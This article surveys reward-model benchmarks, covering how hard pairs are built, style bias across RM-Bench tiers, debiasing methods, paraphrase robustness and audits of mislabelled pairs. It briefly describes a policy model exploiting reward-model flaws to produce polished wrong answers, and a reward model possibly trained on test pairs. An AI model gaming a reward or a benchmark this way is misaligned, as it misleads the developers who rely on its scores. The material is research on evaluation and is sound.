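| Safety | 450 | Comply where they shouldn't | GPT-4o applied written rules; people read half the items |
| Focus | 495 | Answer an altered prompt | People checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Give a wrong answer where several are right | People checked the items |

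The Factuality labels rest on the least direct evidence. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Both models had therefore agreed with every remaining label, but when Malik and colleagues later tested them as judges on this subset, GPT-4o scored 56.8% and Claude 73.3%. The prompt templates were probably different, and the models may have had to grade each response separately in the test, but the drop from full agreement suggests that the judgments behind the labels were not very stable.

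### Do hard pairs resemble the choices a reward model meets in use?

During reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, a reward model compares responses that one policy model wrote to the same prompt. Test pairs resemble this use most closely when a single model wrote both responses. Frick and colleagues designed PPE with this resemblance in mind, and argued that responses spoiled by a researcher or written for a different prompt are unlike anything a reward model is given in training.

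Even so, PPE's correctness pairs cover only some of the choices. If the policy model answers a prompt correctly with probability q, two of its responses differ in correctness with probability

2q(1 − q).

If two answers are each independently right with probability q, the chance that exactly one is right is 50% when q is 0.5 and 18% when q is 0.9. When q is 0.9, both answers are right in 81% of pairs, and a benchmark of right-against-wrong pairs can't show which of two right answers the reward model prefers. Those preferences still matter in reinforcement learning, because they push the policy model towards some kinds of right answer over others.

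The responses also change as policy models improve. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses from a newer policy model, so Meta collected new comparisons every week. The responses in a public benchmark stay fixed. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a new design this September on RewardBench 2, PPE, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose responses all come from models of 2025 or earlier.

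There is still a case for artificial traps. Frick and colleagues point out that the more responses a policy model generates, the more likely one of them is to exploit a flaw in the reward model. A polished answer to the wrong question may be rare among a policy model's first few responses, but if the reward model overrates such answers, training will make them common. Meta's researchers, by contrast, held that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the policy model.

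## Can difficulty tiers tell a preference for substance from a preference for style?

Most test pairs differ in both content and style, so a correct verdict doesn't show which one determined the reward model's choice. To separate them, Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench, which presents every right and wrong answer in three styles and compares all the combinations. This shows whether a reward model still picks the right answer when the wrong one looks better.

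### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses. In maths and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, checked them against the known solution or with unit tests, and kept one right answer and one wrong one. For chat, GPT-4o answered 519 factual questions and then rewrote each answer to include a single error, such as giving the human knee a "middle cruciate ligament", following a prompt with 23 examples. People checked that the original answer was correct and that the rewritten one contained the error, and only about a third of the questions passed.

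GPT-4o was instructed to be over-cautious so that it would refuse harmless requests that only sound alarming. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses, so on pairs containing them a reward model could still choose by recognizing which model wrote each response.

By default, GPT-4o writes long answers with headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues used these as the most elaborate of three styles. They then had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarise that version to make a concise one. The correct chat answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise version.

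Each prompt has three right answers and three wrong ones, which make nine comparisons. In the Easy tier the right answer has the richer style, for example a right answer in Markdown against a concise wrong one. In the Normal tier both answers have the same style, and in the Hard tier the wrong answer has the richer one. Each tier's accuracy is the average over three of the nine comparisons. All three tiers use the same six answers, so the errors are no subtler in Hard than in Easy, and the tiers differ only in which answer has the richer style.

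### Three imaginary judges

Suppose one judge looks only at style. It picks the answer with the richer style and guesses when the styles match. A second judge looks only at substance. It spots the error on 40% of the prompts and guesses on the rest, so it is right 70% of the time regardless of style. A third, mixed judge also spots the error on 40% of the prompts, but on the rest it chooses by style, as the first judge does.

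Each cell of the grid shows the percentage accuracy of the style judge, the substance judge and the mixed judge, in that order.

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer in Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | 50 / 70 / 70 | 0 / 70 / 40 | 0 / 70 / 40 |
| **Right answer detailed** | 100 / 70 / 100 | 50 / 70 / 70 | 0 / 70 / 40 |
| **Right answer in Markdown** | 100 / 70 / 100 | 100 / 70 / 100 | 50 / 70 / 70 |

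The diagonal is the Normal tier, the cells below it are Easy and the cells above it are Hard.

| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Substance only | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Mixed | 100 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

The substance judge and the mixed judge have the same average because the mixed judge loses on Hard exactly what it gains on Easy. They differ in the gap between Easy and Hard, which is 0 for the substance judge and 60 points for the mixed judge.

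The gap has an exact meaning for any judge that scores each answer separately. Every Easy comparison has a mirror image in Hard, with the two styles swapped between the right and the wrong answer. If the richer style wins both times, style has decided the matter, much as position has when a verdict flips with the order of the responses. Leaving ties aside,

Easy accuracy − Hard accuracy = share of mirrored comparisons where the richer style wins both − share where the plainer style wins both.

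The gap is a net figure, so it can be small even when style strongly affects a judge's choices, if the judge prefers rich answers to some prompts and plain answers to others.

### What the tiers showed in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested 36 reward models. These five show how differently the same kind of average can come about.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
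| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1 | 56.3 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B classifier (Chatbot Arena data) | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

BTRM and SOLAR ranked next to each other, a tenth of a point apart, although BTRM strongly favoured the richer style and SOLAR mildly favoured the plainer one. The Tulu classifier came close to the imaginary style judge. Thirteen of the top twenty models scored below 50% on Hard, and Liu and colleagues concluded that many reward models judged style more than content. That description fits the Tulu classifier but is too harsh for Skywork's model, which was right on three quarters of the Normal comparisons, though style decided at least 42% of its mirrored ones. The problem has since shrunk among the best models. *Patterning in Practice* credits Skywork's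 second series, trained on 26 million curated pairs, with state-of-the-art resistance to both cues.

Hard accuracy should be read alongside Normal accuracy, where the two responses match in style. Skywork's model scored low on both hard maths (28.4%) and hard code (30.7%), but for different reasons. On Normal, it scored 65.9% in maths and 56.9% in code. It could often identify the correct answer in maths, but style overrode correctness on Hard, whereas in code it could barely distinguish right from wrong even when styles matched. SOLAR scored 60.0% on hard maths, more than twice the score of Skywork's model, but 52.3% on Normal and 44.5% on Easy. It could hardly identify the correct solution and tended to favour the shorter one.

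Opposite style preferences in different domains can also cancel out. The DPA model in the table favoured the plainer answer in chat, maths and code, by 10 to 19 points, and the richer one in safety, by 28, yet its overall gap of only −2.9 points suggests indifference to style. Another model, internlm2-7b-reward, had a gap of 8.5 points in maths and 73 in chat. A single figure for "style bias" is a poor guide to how such a model would behave on a particular kind of prompt.

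### Does removing the bias cost accuracy on Easy pairs?

If a method works by suppressing a reward model's preference for style, accuracy on Easy should fall. Turning the mixed judge into the substance judge lowers Easy from 100% to 70%, raises Hard from 40% to 70% and leaves Normal unchanged. A loss on Easy therefore isn't a defect in itself, but a loss on Normal is, because it means the model has become worse at spotting errors. Accuracy can rise in all three tiers only if the model gets better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones.

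*SteerRM* (2026) suppresses style directly, without retraining the reward model. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate features. It compares Markdown and plain-text versions of the same content to find the features that respond to formatting, then switches those features off while the reward model is scoring. According to the figures quoted in *Patterning in Practice*, Ai2's Tulu-3-8B-RM had the largest gain on Hard in the main experiments. It gained 10.3 points there and lost 5.5 on Easy and 0.2 on Normal, which is close to what a successful correction should produce.

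*Patterning in Practice* changes the training data instead. The researchers started from a reward model trained in the ordinary way on 74,508 preference pairs. They sampled many slightly altered copies of its weights and recorded each copy's loss on the training pairs and on the RM-Bench tiers. If the copies that do well on a certain training pair also tend to do well on Hard, then giving that pair more weight should help on Hard. The "susceptibility" of a tier to a training pair expresses this as a covariance:

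susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the tier, loss on the pair − average training loss).

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight would lower the tier's loss. The researchers aimed for higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard. They solved for the smallest change in the weights that should achieve this, then trained a new model on the reweighted pairs. About 5% of the pairs got negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs.

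Averaged over five training runs, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and Normal fell by 1.5 points. The overall average hardly changed, but the domains differed a lot. In chat, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 61 points to almost nothing while Normal rose slightly, a very good result. In code, the gap stayed at 44 points. On harmless requests that only sound alarming, Easy fell by 44 points and Normal by 17, so the new model was worse at telling a helpful answer from a needless refusal.

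The researchers traced much of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal lost to an answer at least twice as long. The method cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels on 27% of them, presumably because they resemble pairs that teach a model to favor longer answers. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop on Easy in that group from 44 points to 13 and kept the overall gain on Hard.

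A target with separate goals for each domain avoided most of the damage but gained less on Hard. It also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. The target and the test both came from RM-Bench, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark gives a fully independent check.

Another idea is a multi-objective model, which scores attributes such as correctness and verbosity separately and decides by their weighted sum. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two such models with seven ordinary ones of similar standing on RewardBench. One of the two, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the best Hard score of the nine, 56.1%, but the lowest Easy score, 81.0%. The two multi-objective models also had the lowest Normal scores, though by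 very little.

A penalty on verbosity can do this through the weighted sum. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.4 on correctness and helpfulness, and the longer answer loses 0.5 for verbosity. On a Hard comparison the wrong answer is longer, so the right one wins by 0.9. On the mirrored Easy comparison the right answer is longer, so it loses by 0.1. Penalties can also affect Normal pairs, because the model's predicted verbosity and complexity often differ even between two answers in the same style.

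Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train one model on attribute scores and on ordinary preference pairs together. With Mistral 7B as the base, this raised the attribute scorer's RM-Bench average from 52.0% to 64.4% in one setting. They didn't report the tiers, but for a model of each kind they did report the average lead of the right answer in helpfulness, separately for right verdicts, wrong verdicts and all verdicts together. The share of right verdicts follows from these:

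share right = (average over all − average when wrong) / (average when right − average when wrong).

For Hard this gives (0.26 + 0.08) / (0.78 + 0.08), or about 40%, without joint training, and (0.28 + 0.34) / (0.77 + 0.34), or about 56%, with it. By the same method, Normal rose from about 54% to 69% and Easy from about 68% to 76%, so Hard improved without a loss on Easy. But the jointly trained model also trained on 40,000 more preference pairs, which may account for much of the improvement.

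Changing how a classifier computes its score can weaken or strengthen its bias toward style. A classifier normally uses the model's internal state at the last token. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) adds layers to refine the internal states, then combines the last token's state with two kinds of average over the tokens, in proportions that depend on the prompt and the response. With Qwen3-8B as the base, accuracy on Hard rose from 34.8% to 43.0%, while Easy stayed at about 93%. With the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, Hard fell from 34.7% to 21.1% even though the overall average rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, so the tiers don't support the paper's description of this result as a balanced improvement.

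The table collects the changes in points. The figures for joint training are the rough ones worked out above.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SteerRM*, Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, one target per tier | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| *Patterning in Practice*, one per tier and domain | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| Joint training (Zhang and colleagues) | +8 | +15 | +16 |
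| *AdaJudge*, Qwen3-8B | +0.4 | +2.9 | +8.2 |
| *AdaJudge*, Phi-3.5-mini | +13.1 | +5.8 | −13.6 |

The methods that suppress style raised scores on Hard but lowered them on Easy. In the two cases where the Hard score rose without a drop on Easy, the Normal score rose too, so those models had probably become better at finding errors.

Whether the substance judge's lower accuracy on Easy comparisons matters depends on how often the richer response is the better one. RM-Bench has equal numbers of Easy and Hard comparisons, but *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier work finding that the longer response is the chosen one 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. On a test with 60% Easy and 40% Hard comparisons, the mixed judge would score 76% and the substance judge 70%, though both spot the same errors. This helps explain why ordinary training produces style bias, and a model corrected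 for that bias may well score worse on a benchmark drawn from such datasets.

### Is style the only thing that changes between the tiers?

The grid isolates style only if rewriting an answer leaves its content unchanged, and RM-Bench's statistics cast doubt on that. Removing Markdown should shorten a text only slightly, but in the safety domain it cut the average right answer from 385 tokens to 172, so much of the content must have been removed too. In the published example about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the right answer describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, but the detailed plain-text version omits all three.

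Rewriting an answer in a different style can also change its error. In one coding example, the program should round halves away from zero, but the wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which doesn't do this. The detailed version of the wrong answer also claims that the built-in function rounds this way, while the concise version only uses it. The false claim gives a reader more to object to, which could make that Hard comparison easier than its Normal counterpart.

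Brevity may not be merely a matter of style. The concise chat answers in RM-Bench average 40 tokens, about two sentences. If someone asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat, a full account that wrongly uses the term "entanglement" may teach them more than a correct sentence. RM-Bench always counts the correct sentence as better. That is defensible, since a reader who doesn't know the subject can't see the mistake, but a reward model that prefers the longer answer is not necessarily rewarding its formatting. Part of the gap between Easy and Hard may reflect a preference for completeness, separate from the effect of any wrong labels. *RMGAP* avoids this problem because each prompt was written to suit one particular response.

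RM-Bench also doesn't separate length from Markdown. It has no short answers with Markdown, and its Markdown versions are longer than the plain ones in every domain. A gain on Hard can therefore come from length alone. The reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* seems to be an example, since its weights had almost no relation to headings, bullets or numbered lists among training pairs of nearly equal length.

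Even the Normal tier isn't perfectly matched for length. The wrong chat answers are about 16% longer than the right ones in both detailed styles, so a model that scores longer answers higher would lose some points there too.

There are many other cues. Liu and colleagues noticed that one Tulu model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, a preference the tiers don't measure. They suspected that stock phrases such as "think step by step" might also sway some models. Equal scores on Easy, Normal and Hard would show that a model has no net preference for length or Markdown in these answers, but not that it judges by substance.

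### Rewording the text

A more general approach is to make edits that shouldn't change the verdict and check whether they do. *reWordBench* (2025) does this to RewardBench, using many kinds of edit that preserve either the meaning of the text or the ranking of the responses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) sorts these edits into three families, one of them specifically for code, maths and safety prompts, and notes that even minor edits caused large drops in accuracy. All of the top RewardBench models that *reWordBench* tested were brittle. Training with a regularisation term that discourages this instability made the models more consistent.

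The drop in accuracy is more informative than the changes in verdicts. If a model were merely erratic, rewording would correct some wrong verdicts as well as reverse some right ones, and its accuracy would stay about the same. A drop suggests that the original wording helped the model, perhaps because its developers had trained it on similar text or picked it for its RewardBench score. Poor paraphrases could also explain the drop. Language models wrote some of them, with only a small manual check that the meaning had survived, and a loose paraphrase can blur the difference that made one response better.

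Zhou and Li give each prompt in *RMGAP* two paraphrases and leave its four responses unchanged. A model counts as consistent on a prompt if it ranks the four responses in the same order under all three wordings. Random rankings would pass this test about once in 576 tries. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the model with the highest pairwise accuracy, passed on 57.95% of prompts. One swapped pair out of six is enough to fail, so the model may have kept most of its preferences on the prompts it failed. But at least 7% of its pairwise preferences changed with the wording of the prompt.

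Consistency alone doesn't make a reward model accurate. A rule that always prefers the longer response would be perfectly consistent, because it doesn't depend on the prompt, but it would score only 50% on *RMGAP*. The two DPO models that Zhou and Li tested had consistency scores of 55.87% and 58.76%, about the same as the Skywork model, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%.

Chat models that ranked all four responses at once had the opposite problem. Qwen3-235B's pairwise accuracy was 69.77%, close to the Skywork model's 69.97%, but it gave the same ranking under all three wordings of the prompt only 16.34% of the time. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders. But they also shuffled the responses before showing them to these models, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from the order of the responses rather than the wording of the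 prompt.

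## Are the hardest pairs hard, or are they mislabelled?

When a reward model's choice differs from the label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or neither response may be better. The last two possibilities matter most on the hardest pairs, because as reward models improve, bad labels make up a growing share of the pairs they still miss.

### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who had produced none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. Experts disagree too. Stiennon and colleagues found that the researchers on their summarisation project agreed with each other on 73% of pairs, give or take four points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed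 with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. People seem to agree more about harmlessness than helpfulness. The students who annotated pairs for *RMB* (2024), another reward model benchmark, agreed on 86% of harmlessness judgements and 70% of helpfulness judgements.

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times on 68% of them. When the first preference was slight, they preferred the same response again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), not much better than chance.

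These rates limit how well a reward model can predict a single person's vote, but the limit isn't simply the agreement rate. Suppose a share s of people prefer the more popular response in a pair. Two people picked at random agree with probability s² + (1 − s)², while a reward model that always picks the popular response matches a single vote with probability s. If s is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that s is 83.6%, so the best possible accuracy is also 83.6%. If people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy is only 72.6%. In general, for an agreement rate a,

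a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Real data contain both sorts of pair. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show two pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' data. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other. Lambert and colleagues' ceiling of 60 to 70% for the older test sets may therefore be too low. Agreement rates in that range would allow an accuracy of up to 72 to 82%.

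*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, on open-ended prompts, reward models' scores track human ratings less closely when the two responses are of similar quality or the annotators disagree. The researchers suspect that reward models learn mostly from pairs on which people agree. But correlations tend to fall when the ratings are close together or noisy, so the drop doesn't show that the reward models judge these pairs badly.

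None of this limits accuracy when a response can be checked. A cube with sides of length 4 has a surface area of 96, even if most people would vote for a well-written answer of 144. A perfect reward model would score 100% on such pairs, as long as the labels are right.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better response with probability p, and a share e of the labels are wrong. Its verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

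observed accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If a reward model's true accuracy is 95% and 5% of the labels are wrong, its observed accuracy is 90.5%. If 20% of the labels are wrong, its observed accuracy is 77%, and even a perfect model would score only 80%. A model that guesses scores 50% at either error rate. Wrong labels multiply each model's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. The gaps between models shrink by the same factor, so a true lead of five points becomes 4.5 points when 5% of labels are wrong and three points when 20% are.

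The formula also gives the share of a model's apparent mistakes in which the model was right and the label wrong. The figures in the table are percentages, calculated on the assumption that 5% of labels are wrong.

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy | Apparent mistakes caused by a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68.0 | 11 |
| 80 | 77.0 | 17 |
| 90 | 86.0 | 32 |
| 95 | 90.5 | 50 |
| 99 | 94.1 | 84 |

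A developer who reads through a weak reward model's failures will mostly find real mistakes, but most of a very good model's apparent failures will come from faults in the benchmark.

In practice, the errors are often not independent. If c is the share of pairs on which the model and the label are both wrong, then

observed accuracy = p − e + 2c.

A model with 95% true accuracy would score 100% if its errors exactly matched the errors in the labels. This could happen if the annotators and the model both favour longer responses, or if the model was trained on the test labels.

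### Do stronger models agree with the label more often?

Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels by running 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four were preference benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), and three were sets of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Six of the models were dedicated reward models, and the rest were language models released between 2023 and 2026.

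On a hard pair with a correct label, weak models guess and strong ones tend to agree with the label. On a mislabelled pair, strong models tend to disagree with it. Land and Bikel describe each item by a curve with four parameters:

P(model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how steeply agreement changes with ability. The floor, c, is the probability for a very weak model, usually about the level of guessing. The ceiling, d, is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one. (The c and e in this formula are not the ones in the formulas above: e is the base of natural logarithms.)

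Land and Bikel first remove 1,822 items that carry no useful information, mostly because every generative model gave the same answer. Next, they estimate each model's ability from 16,300 items on which generally better models did better. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1, which makes the curve rise towards full agreement, and once with d set to 0, which makes it fall towards none. If the falling curve fits the models' answers better, they flag the item.

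They flagged 874 items, about 5% of the total. To check the flags, they gave GPT-5.4 each item together with the reasoning of up to three models on each side, and asked whether the label was right, wrong or a matter of taste. Leaving aside matters of taste, the label was wrong on 95% of the 200 items with the strongest flags. Across all 874, it was wrong or a matter of taste on 81%, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But there are about 18,000 unflagged items, so those rates imply that the method catches roughly 710 questionable labels and misses about 550.

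Most of the signal comes from a much simpler measure, which is how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the label. Ranking items by this count gives a precision of 91.5% in the top 200.

### Which subsets have the most suspect labels?

The table gives the share of items flagged in the preference benchmarks, after the removal of uninformative items.

| Benchmark | Flagged items (%) |
|---|---|
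| RM-Bench chat | Easy 15, Normal 13, Hard 32 |
| RM-Bench code | Easy 10, Normal 12, Hard 12 |
| RM-Bench maths | Easy 2, Normal 1, Hard 3 |
| RM-Bench safety | Easy 6, Normal 5, Hard 5 |
| RewardBench | Chat 13, Chat Hard 10, Safety 4, Reasoning under 1 |
| RewardBench 2 | Precise instructions 21, Factuality 10, Focus 10, Math 9, Safety 7 |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge 14, Math 7, Reasoning 5, Coding 3 |

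Harder subsets don't generally have more suspect labels. RewardBench's Chat Hard section has slightly fewer than its easy Chat section. In RM-Bench, the share of suspect labels is about the same across difficulty tiers except in chat, where the Hard tier has more than twice the share of the other two because it pairs a very short right answer with a long wrong one.

One of these prompts asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The chosen response restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected response includes a working program. Another prompt asks how to make escargot, and the chosen response is a one-sentence summary of a recipe. Every generative model rejected the answer labelled as better on 27 items across all the benchmarks, and 15 of these were hard chat pairs from RM-Bench.

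These labels weaken the evidence that reward models prefer style to substance in chat. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.9% on the hard chat pairs. If every flagged label were wrong and the model had picked the other response each time, its corrected score would be about 66%. The true score is probably between the two. But the model also scored 28.4% on hard maths, where only 3% of the items are suspect, so label errors can explain very little of that failure.

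### Where the wrong labels come from

The most common cause is a mechanical rule used instead of judging quality. RM-Bench's short chat answers are one example. In LLMBar, the rule is that a response written for a similar but different question is worse. One prompt asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface. The chosen response gives advice such as using a smooth surface. The rejected one, apparently written for a question about warping, recommends glue, a hotter print bed and a wider base, which would solve both problems. In one of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, GPT-4 gave higher ratings to a long answer about business etiquette in Japan that wrongly says women are expected to lead meetings.

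Other errors come from older datasets. One problem in GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, is to work out how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The reference answer is 150, but the correct answer is 240. One JudgeBench question is about how far a hawk's falling prey travels. The original textbook answer was 209.1 metres, but 198.7 was marked as correct when the problem was converted to multiple choice for a later benchmark, and the mistake carried over into JudgeBench. Both responses in the JudgeBench pair for this question are wrong.

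In some pairs, neither response is better. In one, both responses contain exactly the same function, with slightly different explanations. In another, the chosen slogan for an environmental charity is plain and the rejected one is more poetic. Land and Bikel point out that such pairs can still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but in a benchmark each one is scored as if its label were correct.

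### Can the strongest models be wrong together?

The main weakness of the audit is that GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts used to measure its precision. The method flags items on which strong models reject the label, and GPT-5.4 is also a strong model, so it may make the same mistakes. Removing it from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but this doesn't rule out a mistake that all the models share. Land and Bikel themselves also read every item with a stronger flag, except the expert science questions, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when the choice was a matter of taste.

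Those science questions, from GPQA Diamond, show how the method can fail. Experts wrote and validated them, yet the method flagged six of the 165. Weak models guessed more or less at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy therefore fell as models got stronger, as it does when a label is wrong.

The 21% for RewardBench 2's precise instructions is probably inflated in a similar way, because models often prefer a fluent response that breaks the stated constraint. One prompt asks for at least ten palindromes of five letters or more. None of the four responses meets this requirement. The chosen one has seven, and the best rejected one has eight. GPT-5.4 still endorsed the label, apparently because it relied on other models' miscounts. Land and Bikel reviewed only eight of the 23 flagged items in this subset by hand, because the flags on the rest were too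 weak.

The method also needs many models. With 29 models instead of 114, precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 90%, and with seven it fell to 71%.

### A reward model that agrees with the wrong labels

Most of the six reward models disagreed with the flagged labels about as often as other models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from Skywork's second series, which agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. It did not agree unusually often on the multiple-choice questions.

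One possible reason is that the model's training data included some of the test pairs (contamination). That data came from a collection of 40 million preference pairs, drawn from the same public sources as many benchmarks, so test pairs could have got in by accident. Another possibility is that the developers used benchmark scores to choose among versions of the model or to guide the generation of new training data. Land and Bikel couldn't test either explanation because Skywork hasn't released the training data for this series.

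A reward model could also agree with a benchmark's labels without ever having seen the benchmark, if it has learned the same rule used to assign them. About 70% of the flagged preference items are from RM-Bench, and nearly half of those are in the Hard tier, where a plain answer is labelled better than an elaborate one. A reward model trained to ignore length and formatting would agree with many of those labels. This can't be the full explanation, because more than half of the flagged RM-Bench items are in the other two tiers.

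This could substantially affect a leaderboard. Land and Bikel flagged about 10% of the items in the five RewardBench 2 subsets they tested. If the 40-point difference in agreement holds for all the flagged items, it would add about four points to the model's score. If it holds only for the strongest flags, it would add about two points, as much as the gap between first and eighth place in 2025.

### An audit of Anthropic's crowdworker data

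Label errors are easier to find when answers can be checked, but most of the choices in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, are matters of judgement. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited its test set in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*.

They had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assign a probability to the crowdworker's choice in each pair. They then repeated this 15 times, each time showing the model one of the 15 most similar pairs and its label as an example, and averaged the change in probability. A large fall suggests that crowdworkers labelled similar pairs the other way. A large rise can also be a warning sign, because it tends to occur when the model initially gave the crowdworker's choice a very low probability. The researchers flagged the 450 of the 8,552 test pairs with the most extreme average changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each with the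 similar pair that contradicted it most.

Gemini found 191 wrong labels this way. In one, a user who has been drinking says he thinks he is fine to drive. The chosen response suggests that he try driving to find out, and the rejected one suggests a bus or a taxi. Crowdworkers may have made some of these errors by recording the wrong choice, since they had to pick the more helpful response in one task and the more harmful one in another.

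The number of wrong labels depends heavily on which model judges them. Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 checked the same pairs. At least two of them agreed on 118 errors, but all three agreed on only 38. Qwen and Gemma models chose against the label on 73 to 83% of the 191 pairs that Gemini judged mislabelled, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. This is limited evidence that Gemini was right, because the same models also chose against the label on 53 to 61% of the flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared. The audit was selecting pairs that models dispute, and the models may share Gemini's standards.

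Gemini also blamed the label on 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF scored 68.5% on the test set. If 18.4% of the labels are wrong and the errors are independent, its true accuracy is

(0.685 − 0.184) / (1 − 2 × 0.184) = 79%.

The same calculation gives 70% if only a fifth of Gemini's findings are real errors, which is about the share that all three models confirmed. So uncertainty about the labels changes the estimate by around nine points, far more than the usual sampling error on 8,500 pairs.

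### What a person decided about the disputed pairs

When Li and colleagues compared two judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, they had a person settle disputed labels. One member of the team judged 183 items without seeing the labels or the judges' choices. These were all the items in a 990-item sample on which at least one judge had disagreed with the label, plus 20 controls on which both had agreed with it. Claude Fable 5.1 judged the same items separately, and one of the researchers decided the 39 cases where its answer differed from the person's.

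The items that both judges "missed" bear most directly on whether hard pairs are really hard.

| Source | Both judges missed | Person agreed with the label | Person agreed with the judges | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 |

The label was right and both judges were wrong on only 8 of the 29 response pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. The label was wrong on 6, and the person couldn't name a better response on the other 15, often because both were acceptable. In HaluEval, which asks whether a single answer fits the evidence supplied, nearly every "mistake" the judges shared was an error in the label.

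The two judges disagreed on 69 JudgeBench pairs. The person sided with GPT-6 on 57 of them, with JEV on one and with neither on 11. Correcting the labels slightly widened GPT-6's lead on JudgeBench, from 14.6 points to 16.0. So most of the pairs the judges disagreed on were difficult and correctly labelled, unlike most of the pairs that both got wrong.

A score far below 50% can also be a sign of mislabelling. On 311 items that at least ten of 13 other judges got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%. Both may make the same errors as the other judges, but Li and colleagues consider many of those labels questionable.

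The study is limited because the person knew its purpose and members of the team made the final decisions. The sample also consists mainly of disputed items, so it can't show how common label errors are overall. On RewardBench, the person and Claude agreed on only 58% of the items, which suggests that many of those choices were close.

### What benchmark builders can do

The easiest step is to run a varied set of strong models before releasing a benchmark and read the pairs where they reject the label. Land and Bikel also recommend rechecking labels copied from an older benchmark and repeating the analysis as stronger models arrive. The analysis needs only a record of which items each model got right.

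People aren't always better than language models at rechecking labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when people relabelled a set of human-verified pairs without help from a language model, they matched the original labels only 76 to 81% of the time. A language model guided by human labels, including those of similar pairs, matched 84 to 93%. The paper notes that annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths or coding problem. Using several labellers per pair also helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

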